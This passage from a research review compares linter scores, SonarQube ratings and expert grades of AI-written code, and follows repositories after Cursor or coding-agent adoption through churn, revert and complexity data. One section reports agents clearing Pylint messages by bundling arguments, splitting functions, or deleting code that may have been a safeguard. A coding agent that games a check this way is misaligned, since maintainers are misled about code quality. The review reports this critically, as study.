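|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model trained on this dataset | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
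| CodeHealth | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lines of code (275 or fewer pass) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SonarQube repair time | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Average expert | 0.88 | not given | 0.83 |
| SonarQube rating (A to E) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

CodeHealth matched the majority opinion of experts better than the average expert did. Individual experts depart from that opinion because of personal taste or a hurried reading, so a tool can outdo them by tracking whatever most of them have in common, without understanding code better than a developer does. The average expert agreed with the consensus in 70% of cases. That figure is probably for the full four-point scale, because an F1 of 0.88 implies about 81% agreement on the simpler split.

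The first column also makes every method look good because 78% of the files are maintainable. A tool that approved every file would have an F1 of 0.88, the same as the average expert. Finding the other 22%, about 67 files, is the more useful task. CodeHealth found about 52 of them with six false alarms, and counting lines found about 48 with seven. Only 11% of the files that SonarQube rated B or worse were hard to maintain in the experts' view, half the rate expected from picking files at random.

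The line count may have done well because experts dislike long files as such, or because the long files in these projects happen to be the messy ones. Either way, a tool's extra sophistication isn't worth much for prediction unless the tool beats the line count, and CodeHealth barely did. Its practical advantage is that it identifies the problem, whereas a developer can only respond to a line count by splitting the file.

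Tornhill founded CodeScene and is the main developer of CodeHealth, Borg leads the company's research, and Ezzouhri was an intern there. The independent expert ratings and published data reduce the concern about bias, but the result still applies only to human-written Java files judged one at a time. It is doubtful that it carries over to whole repositories. For example, if a coding agent spread a tangled program over 50 short files, each file would pass the 275-line test.

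### Whether maintainers act on linter findings

Merge decisions are far more plentiful than expert grades. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 pull requests in which coding agents tried to improve the structure of existing code without changing its behavior. Maintainers merged 322 of them (73.5%). Pylint gave usable results for 239 of the merged pull requests, and 129 of these (54%) introduced at least one new message, not counting messages about imports, indentation and other formatting. In 73 of the 129, the agent also removed existing messages.

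The most common new messages were about long lines (6,824 cases) and missing function docstrings (4,775). A maintainer could reasonably ignore most of those. The 157 reports of undefined variables are more worrying, though some may be false alarms.

The 54% figure doesn't show that maintainers ignore linters. Almukhtar and colleagues used their own selection of Pylint rules, so a "new issue" may break a rule that the project has switched off. If a project blocks any change that fails its linter, any messages left at merging are by definition ones its maintainers tolerate. The paper also reports this figure only for merged pull requests, and the figure for rejected ones could be just as high or much higher.

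In their study of pull requests closed without comment, Hasan and colleagues found that 29.8% of accepted Codex pull requests raised the number of Pylint messages, compared with 46.6% of rejected ones. They consider the pattern too weak to explain the decisions, partly because it reversed for Claude Code, for which they had far fewer cases. The difference for Codex is unlikely to be due to chance, but it barely helps predict acceptance, because maintainers accepted about 93% of the changes that raised the count and about 97% of the others. Larger changes also tend to add messages and may be less welcome anyway, so the messages themselves may not have influenced the decisions.

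*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that merges also depend on social processes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's history with the project and connections to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a study of 717 closed pull requests from agents, in which a third of the rejections had no visible reason. Some rejections in Almukhtar and colleagues' data had nothing to do with the code. For example, one maintainer closed a pull request because it had only been a test of Copilot.

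### Size and needless abstraction

The booking program shows how a score and a review can conflict even if neither contains a mistake. Pylint gives Version A 7.5 and Version B 9.0, and SonarQube's debt ratio is also better for Version B. But suppose there are two candidates for Version B, one with sensibly divided files and one in which most files do little except call the next. Both could have the same counts and Pylint score, yet a reviewer might well rank the first above Version A and the second below it. A coupling measure might distinguish the two candidates, but someone would still have to decide how much coupling is too much.

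Version B's higher Pylint score comes entirely from its length. A few minor violations can sharply lower the rating of a very short file. Borg and colleagues give the example of a five-line Java class with three minor violations. SonarQube estimated 35 minutes to repair the code and 150 minutes to write it, so the debt ratio was 23% and the rating was a D. The experts considered the class maintainable. If the same three violations were in 100 lines, the ratio would be 1.2% and the rating would be an A. Experts in this dataset tended to find long files harder to maintain, so dividing by length moved the ratings further from their judgments.

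*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, and divided the number of issues by the number of lines each fix modified. This helps compare fixes of different sizes, but an agent that edits unnecessary lines will get a lower issue density.

Needless abstraction can also improve automated scores. Linters and complexity measures both tend to reward short functions with few branches and inputs, which an agent can usually produce by adding layers. In one change that Almukhtar and colleagues describe, the agent removed Pylint's message about too many arguments by collecting them into a single flexible bundle. The function may need the same information as before, but its first line no longer shows what that is. They also note that splitting a function can clear a message about too many branches by spreading the same branches across several smaller functions.

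Other linter messages disappear because the code that triggered them is deleted or moved. Almukhtar and colleagues examined 100 cases with especially large reductions in messages and listed 140 operations that contributed. Of these, 42 deleted code and at least 11 moved it elsewhere. Some deletions probably removed dead code, which a reviewer would welcome, but others may have removed a safeguard or a feature. The linter's output improves equally in both cases.

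People sometimes disagree about which complexity is needless. The developers in Szych and Schwerk's study were sharply divided over whether DeepSeek's program was overengineered.

### Context and local conventions

A reviewer often compares a change with code that the change doesn't touch. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example in which an agent updated the documentation of Phoenix, an open-source project from Arize, to explain how to evaluate a table of data. The reviewer pointed out that people more commonly use a different function for this, which already existed in another file. The agent's text could have been accurate and free of linter messages while still steering readers away from the usual method.

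Farrag matched the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests with the contents of 2,034 repositories. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named an existing item outside the change. The true share of comments that refer to such items is probably higher, because the method misses many references, such as those that describe a function without naming it.

The odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35 with every tenfold increase in the number of code files. At that rate, a share of 6.5% would become about 8.6% in a repository ten times as large. Most of the increase seems to occur between small and medium-sized repositories. Human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, although Farrag had suspected that agents would need more of these reminders than people do. This cause of disagreement therefore applies to code review in general.

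Running a linter on the whole repository only partly solves the problem. Pylint would read the file with the more common function, but it has no rule about which of two working functions a project prefers. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in the Maintainability Index, which does not measure how well developers name things or how clear the architecture is.

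Local conventions can make a linter too strict as well as too lenient. *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks* (2025) ran Pylint on short route-finding programs by several models. For one standard algorithm, a program by Mistral scored 7.21 and one by Gemini scored 0. Gemini's program had 77 messages, but 66 concerned indentation. Without those it had 11, compared with 19 for Mistral's. A reviewer at a company that uses Gemini's style of indentation might not find it unusual.

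### Requirements and the 87 kinds of issue

Scores and reviews can also diverge because the AI misread the task. In Szych and Schwerk's experiment, one task required a similarity score "for each pair of species". Some models paired a species with itself, such as a horse with a horse, which makes no sense in a family tree. None of the nine programs passed the test of these scores, but all kept their A ratings.

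*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader list of what goes wrong, sorted into 87 types of problem. The list is based on 230 commits in which developers corrected a problem they blamed on AI, 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT or its user acknowledged a mistake in the code, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools. The counts below come from the paper, and the last column is this report's judgement, based on what linters generally check.

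| Type of issue | Instances | Example | Could a linter report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken statement | 35 | A declaration leaves out two required underscores | Yes |
| Missing import | 18 | The code uses a package without importing it | Yes |
| Function or attribute that doesn't exist | 69 | The model invents a method for a library | Usually, if it can work out the type |
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 26 | The model rebuilds a component that the project already has | Only close copies |
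| Wrong parameters | 32 | The number meant for Caps Lock refers to the T key | Wrong number of inputs, but rarely a wrong value |
| Missing edge case | 44 | The code assumes that a list is always there | Sometimes |
| Unsuitable algorithm | 71 | A poll sorts its options alphabetically for no reason | No |
| Missing functionality | 50 | The model drops a feature while adding another | No |
| Invalid fixed value | 15 | A made-up checksum makes the program reject a valid download | No |

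Linters do best on the first three rows, where they often overlap with other checks. A syntax error stops a program from running, so any basic test would catch it. A linter is more useful for catching a call to a method that doesn't exist on a line no test reaches, because Python raises that error only when the line runs. In the last three rows, the code is usually valid but doesn't fit the task or the outside world. Tests can find these faults if someone has written tests that check for them.

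Overengineered solutions and drift from the original architecture are also on the list. A complexity limit may catch some overengineering, but code with too many small layers will pass. A tool can check for architectural drift only after someone has written down the intended architecture, as Gleirscher and colleagues did for their five systems.

Tufano and colleagues traced 70 of these problems to the user's prompt, including 43 to incomplete requirements and 24 to ambiguity. A reviewer who knows what the project needs will mark such code down, even if the AI followed the prompt exactly.

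The counts don't show how common each type of problem is in AI-written code, because researchers could find only problems that somebody had noticed and written about, and the conversations came only from ChatGPT. Unsuitable algorithms turned up 54 times in conversations but only 7 in commits, probably because developers seldom commit obviously wrong programs. A study of finished repositories would therefore miss many of the mistakes that users had corrected earlier.

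Even labelling a problem takes judgement. Two researchers labelled each commit separately. Where both gave at least one label, they chose exactly the same labels only 40% of the time, and they agreed on at least the broad category in 65% of cases. The categories were still changing as they worked, which would lower agreement, but a study comparing linter messages with reviewers' complaints would have to match them using labels like these.

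### How inconsistent grades hide agreement

Random error in two measures makes their correlation look weaker than it is. If the true correlation between a linter score and quality as reviewers see it is r_true, and the two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the correlation a study should expect to observe is

r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, a single reviewer's grades have a reliability of 0.5 and the linter's score has one of 0.95, a little below 1 because missing packages and other differences in setup affect it. The observed correlation is then

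0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.95) = 0.55.

Nearly all of the shortfall in the 0.55 correlation comes from the reviewers' inconsistency, so it doesn't show that the linter misses most of what reviewers care about. Averaging the grades of four reviewers would raise their reliability to 0.8 and the expected correlation to 0.70. If graders were as inconsistent as the students who marked elegance in Messer and colleagues' experiment, where agreement was about 0.10, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.25.

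The same calculation can also correct an observed correlation for annotator noise. In *ICAE-Bench*, an intraclass correlation of 0.37 for one annotator implies a reliability of about 0.64 for the average of three. Dividing the critic's observed correlation with the annotators, 0.47, by the square root of 0.64 gives 0.59. If the critic scores consistently, annotator noise explains part of its poor match with people, but a large gap remains.

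This correction removes only random error, so any preference all the graders share still counts as part of quality. The correction can also mislead when the reliability estimate is poor. With an observed correlation of 0.47, assuming a reliability of 0.3 instead of 0.64 would raise the corrected figure from 0.59 to 0.86. A careful study would also report the uncorrected correlation.

Some of what a rubric fails to predict still follows a pattern. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict human choices, including whether a maintainer would merge a pull request. One kind of model used only things that a program can measure, such as how many tests a change fixes. A second added written criteria that a language model applied, and a third also learned directly from the text and the outcomes. On software tasks,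 the third kind outperformed the second by 8% to 28%, depending on the task. Maintainers and other developers therefore seem to share some preferences that the researchers couldn't capture in written criteria. The researchers tried to rule out irrelevant clues, such as the time of a post, but they don't claim to have proved that the remaining advantage comes from unspoken expertise.

### A study that combines the three measures

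A better study would have many people build the same application from one specification, some with coding agents and some without, so that the totals are directly comparable. It would also need many more than nine repositories. If the observed correlation were 0.55, nine repositories would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.89, which includes zero. Sixty would narrow it to between 0.34 and 0.71.

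The study would run the same tests on every repository before assessing its quality. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written code, calculates complexity and length only for solutions that pass all their tests, because a wrong answer can be simple and look clean. The study should follow that rule for its main comparison but also report how many repositories failed in each group, because a tool that usually fails could otherwise look excellent based on its few successes.

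The researchers would use the same Pylint setup for every repository and choose a handful of structural measures in advance, including lines of code. If they tested 77 measures, as Mao and colleagues did for a different purpose, they could expect about four to correlate with the grades at the usual 5% level by chance.

At least four developers from different companies would grade each repository separately, without knowing who or what wrote the code. Part of the grade could follow the simple method in *RealBench* (2026), where people score each generated repository from 0 to 4 on how well it meets the requirements, and again on how well it matches the intended design. Graders could also plan one specific new feature and list the files they opened and the files they would have to edit.

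Given the findings of *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, the researchers should test whether Pylint, CodeHealth or any other score predicts the grades better than lines of code alone. They should also calculate the correlations between scores and grades separately for human and AI-assisted repositories, because agents may have revised their code to improve its linter score.

Researchers should read the repositories on which the measures differ most. da Mota and Gama have made the source code and SonarQube reports of their nine wildlife apps public, so another team would only need to add expert grades to try this. If graders ranked an app with few SonarQube issues near the bottom, the list of files they opened while planning a new feature could show whether the cause was too many layers, a misread requirement or an unfamiliar style.

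## What happens to repositories after AI-written code is added

A grader who plans a new feature for a repository predicts how hard the work would be, and researchers can check that prediction by having someone do the work. If the code is maintainable, the next developer should be able to change it faster and with fewer faults. This needs a separate test because linter scores and grades may not match how easy the code is to extend. Coding agents did the follow-on work in the experiments by Patel and by Pan, which produced different results. Other researchers have given the work to people, or followed real repositories for months.

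### Churn, reverts and issue survival

Churn is the amount of recently written code that developers change again. If someone adds 100 lines to the booking program and colleagues rewrite or delete 30 of them within three weeks, the churn rate would be 30%, although researchers calculate it in several ways. High churn can mean that the code was faulty, or that people like the feature and developers keep extending it. Low churn can mean that the code was right the first time, that nobody uses it, or that developers are afraid to change it.

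A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. It is a stronger sign of trouble than churn, because someone decided the project was better off without the change. But a team may revert good code because of a delayed launch, or repair bad code instead of reverting it. Researchers often find reverts by searching commit messages for the word "revert", so they miss changes that someone undid by hand without using the word.

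Issue survival is the share of static-analysis messages that remain at a later date. A message can disappear because a developer fixed the problem or deleted the file. It can also remain for years because the problem is harmless.

### Developers who extended someone else's feature

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, who worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, participants added search by time, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers added search by cost without using AI. Each built on a randomly assigned first-phase solution, 40 on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

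| Second-phase result | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

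None of the differences was statistically significant. The interval for time is very wide, so extending AI-assisted code might take anywhere from half as long to about a fifth longer.

A second analysis estimated that developers who inherited code from a habitual AI user were 12.6% faster, but the interval ran from 46% faster to 33% slower. The estimated probability of any speed-up was 76%, and it fell below 40% when the researchers started from the pessimistic assumption that AI makes later work slower. With more data, the starting assumption would have mattered less. CodeHealth, the file score from Borg's employer CodeScene, was 0.10 points higher in this analysis (0.02 to 0.19), which is a clearer result statistically but a tiny difference on a ten-point scale.

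Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 128 developers in the second phase. With 75, they had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks, and for them the researchers mostly used the participants' own estimates instead of the recorded times.

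Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made some of the others give up, the results wouldn't show their difficulties. But the researchers invited about three developers for each first-phase solution, and similar numbers finished in both groups, so dropout probably didn't hide a large effect.

People chose whether to use AI in the first phase, and the AI group included more Java beginners. Random assignment in the second phase doesn't remove differences between the people who wrote the original code, although the second analysis adjusted for their Java skill.

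An average score can rise even when a change makes a repository much larger. One first-phase participant, who used AI heavily, added 10,788 lines to an application that had about 2,500 and got the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase. About 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a large library for styling web pages. The added files were clean, which raised the average, but the next developer would inherit several times as much code.

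The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Nobody handed the entire task to an autonomous agent, so it tested AI assistants, not today's coding agents. It also covered only one further change to a small repository, so it can't show what happens when many such changes accumulate.

### How difference-in-differences works

To study how repositories change as AI-written code accumulates, researchers follow real projects before and after they adopt an AI tool. Most active projects grow even without AI, so a before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting the growth of similar projects that didn't adopt the tool.

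| Invented example | Complexity before | Complexity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Comparison projects | 800 | 960 | +20% |

Without the tool, the adopters should also have grown by 20%, to 1,200. They reached 1,500, so the estimated effect is 1,500/1,200, or an increase of 25%. Researchers usually do this calculation with logarithms, which turn the ratios into a subtraction:

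ln(1.50) − ln(1.20) = ln(1.25).

The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate if neither had adopted the tool. If a team installs Cursor because it is about to build a complicated feature, the estimated effect of Cursor will include the feature's complexity. Researchers check whether the groups followed parallel trends before adoption. Parallel trends make the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because the groups could still have diverged later for another reason.

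### Projects that adopted Cursor or coding agents

Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University use this method on whole open-source repositories, with monthly SonarQube measurements. The first is the study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. (An earlier version, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*, counted 807.)

The second study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), dated adoption from a project's first pull request by a coding agent and included only projects with at least ten such requests. It separated 401 projects with no sign of having used an AI code editor, such as Cursor, before adoption from 117 that had. These are the average changes after adoption, with "ns" for results that weren't statistically significant.

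| Outcome | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (ns) | +36.3% | +3.1% (ns) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (ns) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (ns) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (ns) | +7.9% (ns) | −0.9% (ns) |

Projects that adopted Cursor added roughly three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months, while warnings and complexity stayed high. Projects whose first AI tool was an agent kept more of their extra output, but those that already had an AI editor gained little from adopting an agent.

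Agarwal and colleagues' figure of about 39% for the rise in complexity is the unweighted average of their two groups, even though one is more than three times as large as the other. The result for the smaller group is also less reliable, because that group had only 73 comparison projects and its complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, too early for the agents to have caused it.

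The use of other AI tools may confound the Cursor comparison. He et al. found somewhat larger effects on warnings and complexity in projects without signs of other AI tools, and in projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings made most of the commits. These findings make it more likely that Cursor contributed to the increases.

### Whether more warnings mean worse code or more code

The extra warnings seem to come mainly from the additional code. He and colleagues fitted a second model that accounted for each project's size and recent history. In this model, a doubling of the code was associated with about 80% more warnings, and Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings after allowing for size.

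Complexity still rose by 9% after this adjustment, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 16%. This suggests that Cursor projects became somewhat more complex for their size, though by much less than the headline figure of 41.6%. More code can also be a burden, because someone has to read and maintain it. That work is worthwhile if the code does something useful, but neither SonarQube nor a line count measures usefulness.

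In the same model, complexity and warnings appear to slow later work. The paper reports that doubling complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, and that doubling warnings reduces them by 50.3%. These percentages seem to be miscalculated. The published coefficients, −0.718 and −0.588 on logarithmic scales, imply drops of about 39% and 33% (2^−0.718 is 0.61 and 2^−0.588 is 0.67). The number of lines added is also a doubtful measure of progress, since a team that simplifies its code may add very few.

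The slowdown can't explain why the initial burst of output ended so quickly. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor, by the model's estimates. He and colleagues think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. In line with this, output stayed higher in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

These results are compatible with Marchezan's study of 50 mature projects, in which complexity per function barely changed, because total complexity can still rise if developers add enough functions. The two studies also covered very different projects. Marchezan's had at least 1,000 commits each, whereas the median Cursor adopter had 209 commits and three contributors.

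### Written instructions for coding agents

Many teams add files to their repository that tell AI tools how to work there, for example to use named constants or to run the linter before finishing. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined whether such files are associated with smaller increases in complexity and warnings. They grouped the projects from the coding-agent study by whether each contained any AI configuration files in November 2025. The results reported here are for projects with no earlier use of an AI editor.

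| Change after adopting agents | No configuration files | Configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with configuration files as in projects without them, even though the projects with files had the larger increase in lines added. The files could have helped directly. For example, an instruction to run a linter should reduce the number of warnings almost automatically.

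Each group's increase is statistically significant, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. On the logarithmic scale, the complexity estimates are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If we treat the groups as independent, the difference is 0.187, with a standard error of about 0.14. This calculation is approximate because the groups share comparison projects.

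Projects with configuration files also had more GitHub stars (a median of 174, compared with 55 for the rest), and their developers may have reviewed changes more carefully or used better models. Some teams may have written the files only after agents had been working in the repository for months. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge these alternative explanations and present the results as a hypothesis.

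The study also counts a careless file the same as a detailed one. In a separate sample of company repositories, developers committed 73.8% of such files once and never changed them. Writing a few pages of instructions takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but a team can't tell from this study how much improvement to expect.

### How long the problems in AI-labelled commits last

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* tracks individual problems instead of project totals. After exclusions, it covers 302,579 AI-labelled commits in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. The researchers ran Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep on each changed file, except tests, before and after the commit. They counted a problem as introduced if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

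The study found 484,366 problems introduced by the commits, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were likely runtime errors and 4.7% were security issues. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problems, but those averaged more than 17 each, so a few large or careless commits can strongly affect the total.

AI commits also removed problems. They fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. However, the method counts fixes more readily than new problems. As with the duplicate-code messages in Hasan's study, inserted lines can shift an old problem so far that the program no longer matches it. The program would then count a fix but no new problem, because the commit didn't change the line where the problem reappears. Such mismatches could account for the small net reduction in code smells.

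The researchers then looked for each problem in the latest version of the repository.

| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The oldest problems were about as likely to remain as the newest, possibly because developers fix most problems soon or not at all. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. An undefined variable in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, which would crash the program whenever the line using it ran, lasted 42 days. But the age groups contain different commits, so the table doesn't follow the same problems over time.

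The overall survival rate of 22.7% may also be a poor guide to a typical commit. Two researchers checked 99 problems by hand, and their published accuracy figures imply that 48 had survived. The sample came from a small set of verified commits, so huge commits probably had less influence on it than on the full dataset. The researchers also found that about 14% of the reported problems were false positives.

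The study has no human-written commits for comparison, so it can't show whether problems in AI-written code last unusually long. Tens of thousands of these problems did stay in well-known repositories, though most were code smells such as overly broad error handling.

### Churn and reverts after merging

Much of the public concern about churn comes from GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing developers' work. He et al. cite its report *Coding on Copilot: 2023 Data Suggests Downward Pressure on Code Quality*. GitClear has a commercial interest in its figures on churn and duplication, because it benefits when managers worry about code quality. A trend across many projects could also be due partly or wholly to changes other than AI in the same years.

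Independent evidence on duplication is mixed. Neither Carnegie Mellon study found a significant increase. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found increases of about 15% both in projects with configuration files and in projects without them, but the earlier estimate for nearly the same projects combined was 8%. The results therefore seem to depend on details of the analysis.

Agents can differ more from one another in reverts than they do from people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days in repositories with more than 100 stars. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so later versions of the agents may perform differently.

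| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. The agents may have had different kinds of work, and the comparison is not always within the same repositories, because only 9,750 of the dataset's 33,596 agent pull requests came from the 810 repositories that the human pull requests came from.

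The revert measure is also indirect. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert. The paper does not mention checking that the revert undid the same pull request, so a revert of someone else's change to a frequently edited file could count.

Kraishan measured churn as the number of later commits to the file divided by the number of changed lines in the pull request. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Most of this difference comes from the size of the pull requests, which had a median of 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. Multiplying these medians gives about 2.5 follow-up commits for a typical Claude Code pull request and 2.8 for a human one.

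Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, which tracked what happened to the added lines. They took 1,560 commits from each of five agents and from people, all from merged pull requests from June to August 2025. Nearly half of the human commits kept all their added lines intact after three days. The share was lower for every agent, and agents' code also had more churn after three days, one week and three weeks. The differences were statistically significant but small.

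Popescu and colleagues usually examined the first commit in a pull request, before any review, so some of the churn they found may be ordinary correction before merging. Kraishan counted only changes made after merging. The sample used by Popescu and colleagues also included many small personal projects, where a developer may let an agent write a first version and then reshape it. Both studies can be right if agents' code needs more early rework but, once merged into a popular project, causes no more follow-up work than human code.

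How people use each agent can also affect its revert rate. In Popescu and colleagues' data, the median Codex pull request was merged half a minute after it was opened. The developer had probably reviewed the code elsewhere or judged the change too simple to need much checking. If people discard bad Codex changes before opening a pull request, those failures never appear among the reverts.

### A company that doubled its output

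*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, the share later reverted did not rise, and the share merged stayed about the same.

The number of reverts still rose. For the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts. For example, a team that started with 100 pull requests and 10 reverts would now have 180 and 14. The share reverted would fall from 10% to 7.8%, but the team would have four more reverts.

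The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled and automated review replaced some of the human work. A stable revert rate is less reassuring if people were checking less closely, because reviewers and users may have missed bad changes.

The researchers warn that merge and revert rates don't measure defects, service failures or maintainability. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. The findings don't conflict with the rise in complexity across whole repositories that adopted Cursor, because they cover individual pull requests or developers, and a change that stays in place for years can still make later changes harder.
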